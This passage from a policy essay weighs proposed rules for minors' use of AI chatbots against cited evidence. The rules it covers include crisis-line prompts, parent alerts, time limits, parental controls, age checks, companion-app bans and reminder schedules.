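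How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does in response. If a company shows a teenager a crisis line's number by mistake, the teenager loses a few seconds, so the company can reasonably show it on weak evidence. Mistakenly alerting a parent can do more harm, by revealing a private conversation or starting a dangerous argument at home. Laws that require action only for imminent threats reduce the number of children involved but make each true case harder to find, as the last row shows. OpenAI has people review possible cases before it alerts a parent, which should reduce false alarms but means that a stranger reads some of the child's messages.

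### Time limits, parents and age checks

Limiting the length of a session addresses a known problem, because safeguards have tended to weaken as conversations grow longer. The limit will help only if the next session starts afresh, and it will matter less if OpenAI's reported improvements hold up. The evidence for a daily limit is weaker. In the British trial, people became attached with five to ten minutes of use a day. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), children who had used AI the day before their interview had spent about an hour on it, so a two-hour limit would affect only the heaviest users. Those users may be in the most danger, but the evidence from limits on gaming is discouraging. David Zendle and colleagues studied more than 7 billion hours of play after China limited minors' gaming in 2019 and found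 no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen, although their data did not identify which players were minors.

Most children who saw something inappropriate told no adult, so parental controls could help, but few parents use them. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its controls, when the app had about 20 million American users under 18. The children who most need supervision may also be the least likely to have a parent who sets it up. Protective defaults that only a parent can loosen work without any setup, so they are better supported than a requirement that companies offer controls.

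Other duties depend on age assurance, which protects nobody by itself. The evidence against self-declaration is strong. Most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used one, including 36 per cent of 9-year-olds. Ofcom's tracking of pornography sites suggests that stricter checks stop many children, but some find a site without checks or use a VPN.

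### Bans

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI became less lonely, which is some of the best evidence for bans. But the participants were ChatGPT users who volunteered for a study and knew they could go back. An attached teenager who loses a companion permanently may react differently. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by Character.AI users and found emotional attachment in about a fifth of them, including accounts of intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than most users. Their grief is a reason to phase in a ban and offer human support. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) notes that Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day while phasing out their access. No published study appears to have tracked whether those teenagers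 felt better, returned to their friends or moved to another chatbot.

A ban on companion apps removes the products in the news, including some that were designed to encourage attachment, but probably not most of the conversations that worry legislators, because people also have these conversations with general assistants. When Kirk and colleagues asked British adults about using AI for company or emotional support, 68 per cent named general assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5 per cent named purpose-built companions. In Common Sense Media's survey, 40 per cent of all the children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most.

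### Acting before the proof arrives

Supporters of the new laws can answer that legislators waited too long for proof that social media was harmful. Common Sense Media points out that by 2009, roughly three years after Facebook opened to the public, about 73 per cent of online American teenagers used social networks. Chatbots have spread at least as fast. If legislators wait until a generation has grown up with them, companies will have built their businesses around the habits the rules would need to change. Legislators can also repeal a mistaken time limit, whereas the deaths are irreversible.

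Precaution is a good argument for acting early, but it supports some duties more than others. Displaying a crisis line's number costs companies almost nothing, and users lose very little when a chatbot stops pressing them to stay. Companies can adopt both measures without knowing exactly how many deaths they would prevent. Precaution is a poor reason to require hourly reminders, because the reminders themselves might hurt the loneliest users. It also cannot justify every ban, since some teenagers may depend on a chatbot for help they would not seek from an adult.

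Legislators acted too late on social media, and they also let companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. Chatbot companies could vary the timing of reminders among users and learn within weeks whether the reminders help, with independent researchers checking for signs of distress. A rougher version of this experiment will begin in January, when Washington starts requiring hourly reminders for minors and neighbouring Oregon starts requiring them every three hours. Researchers could compare how teenagers in the two states respond, if companies do not apply the hourly schedule everywhere and someone makes them release the data.
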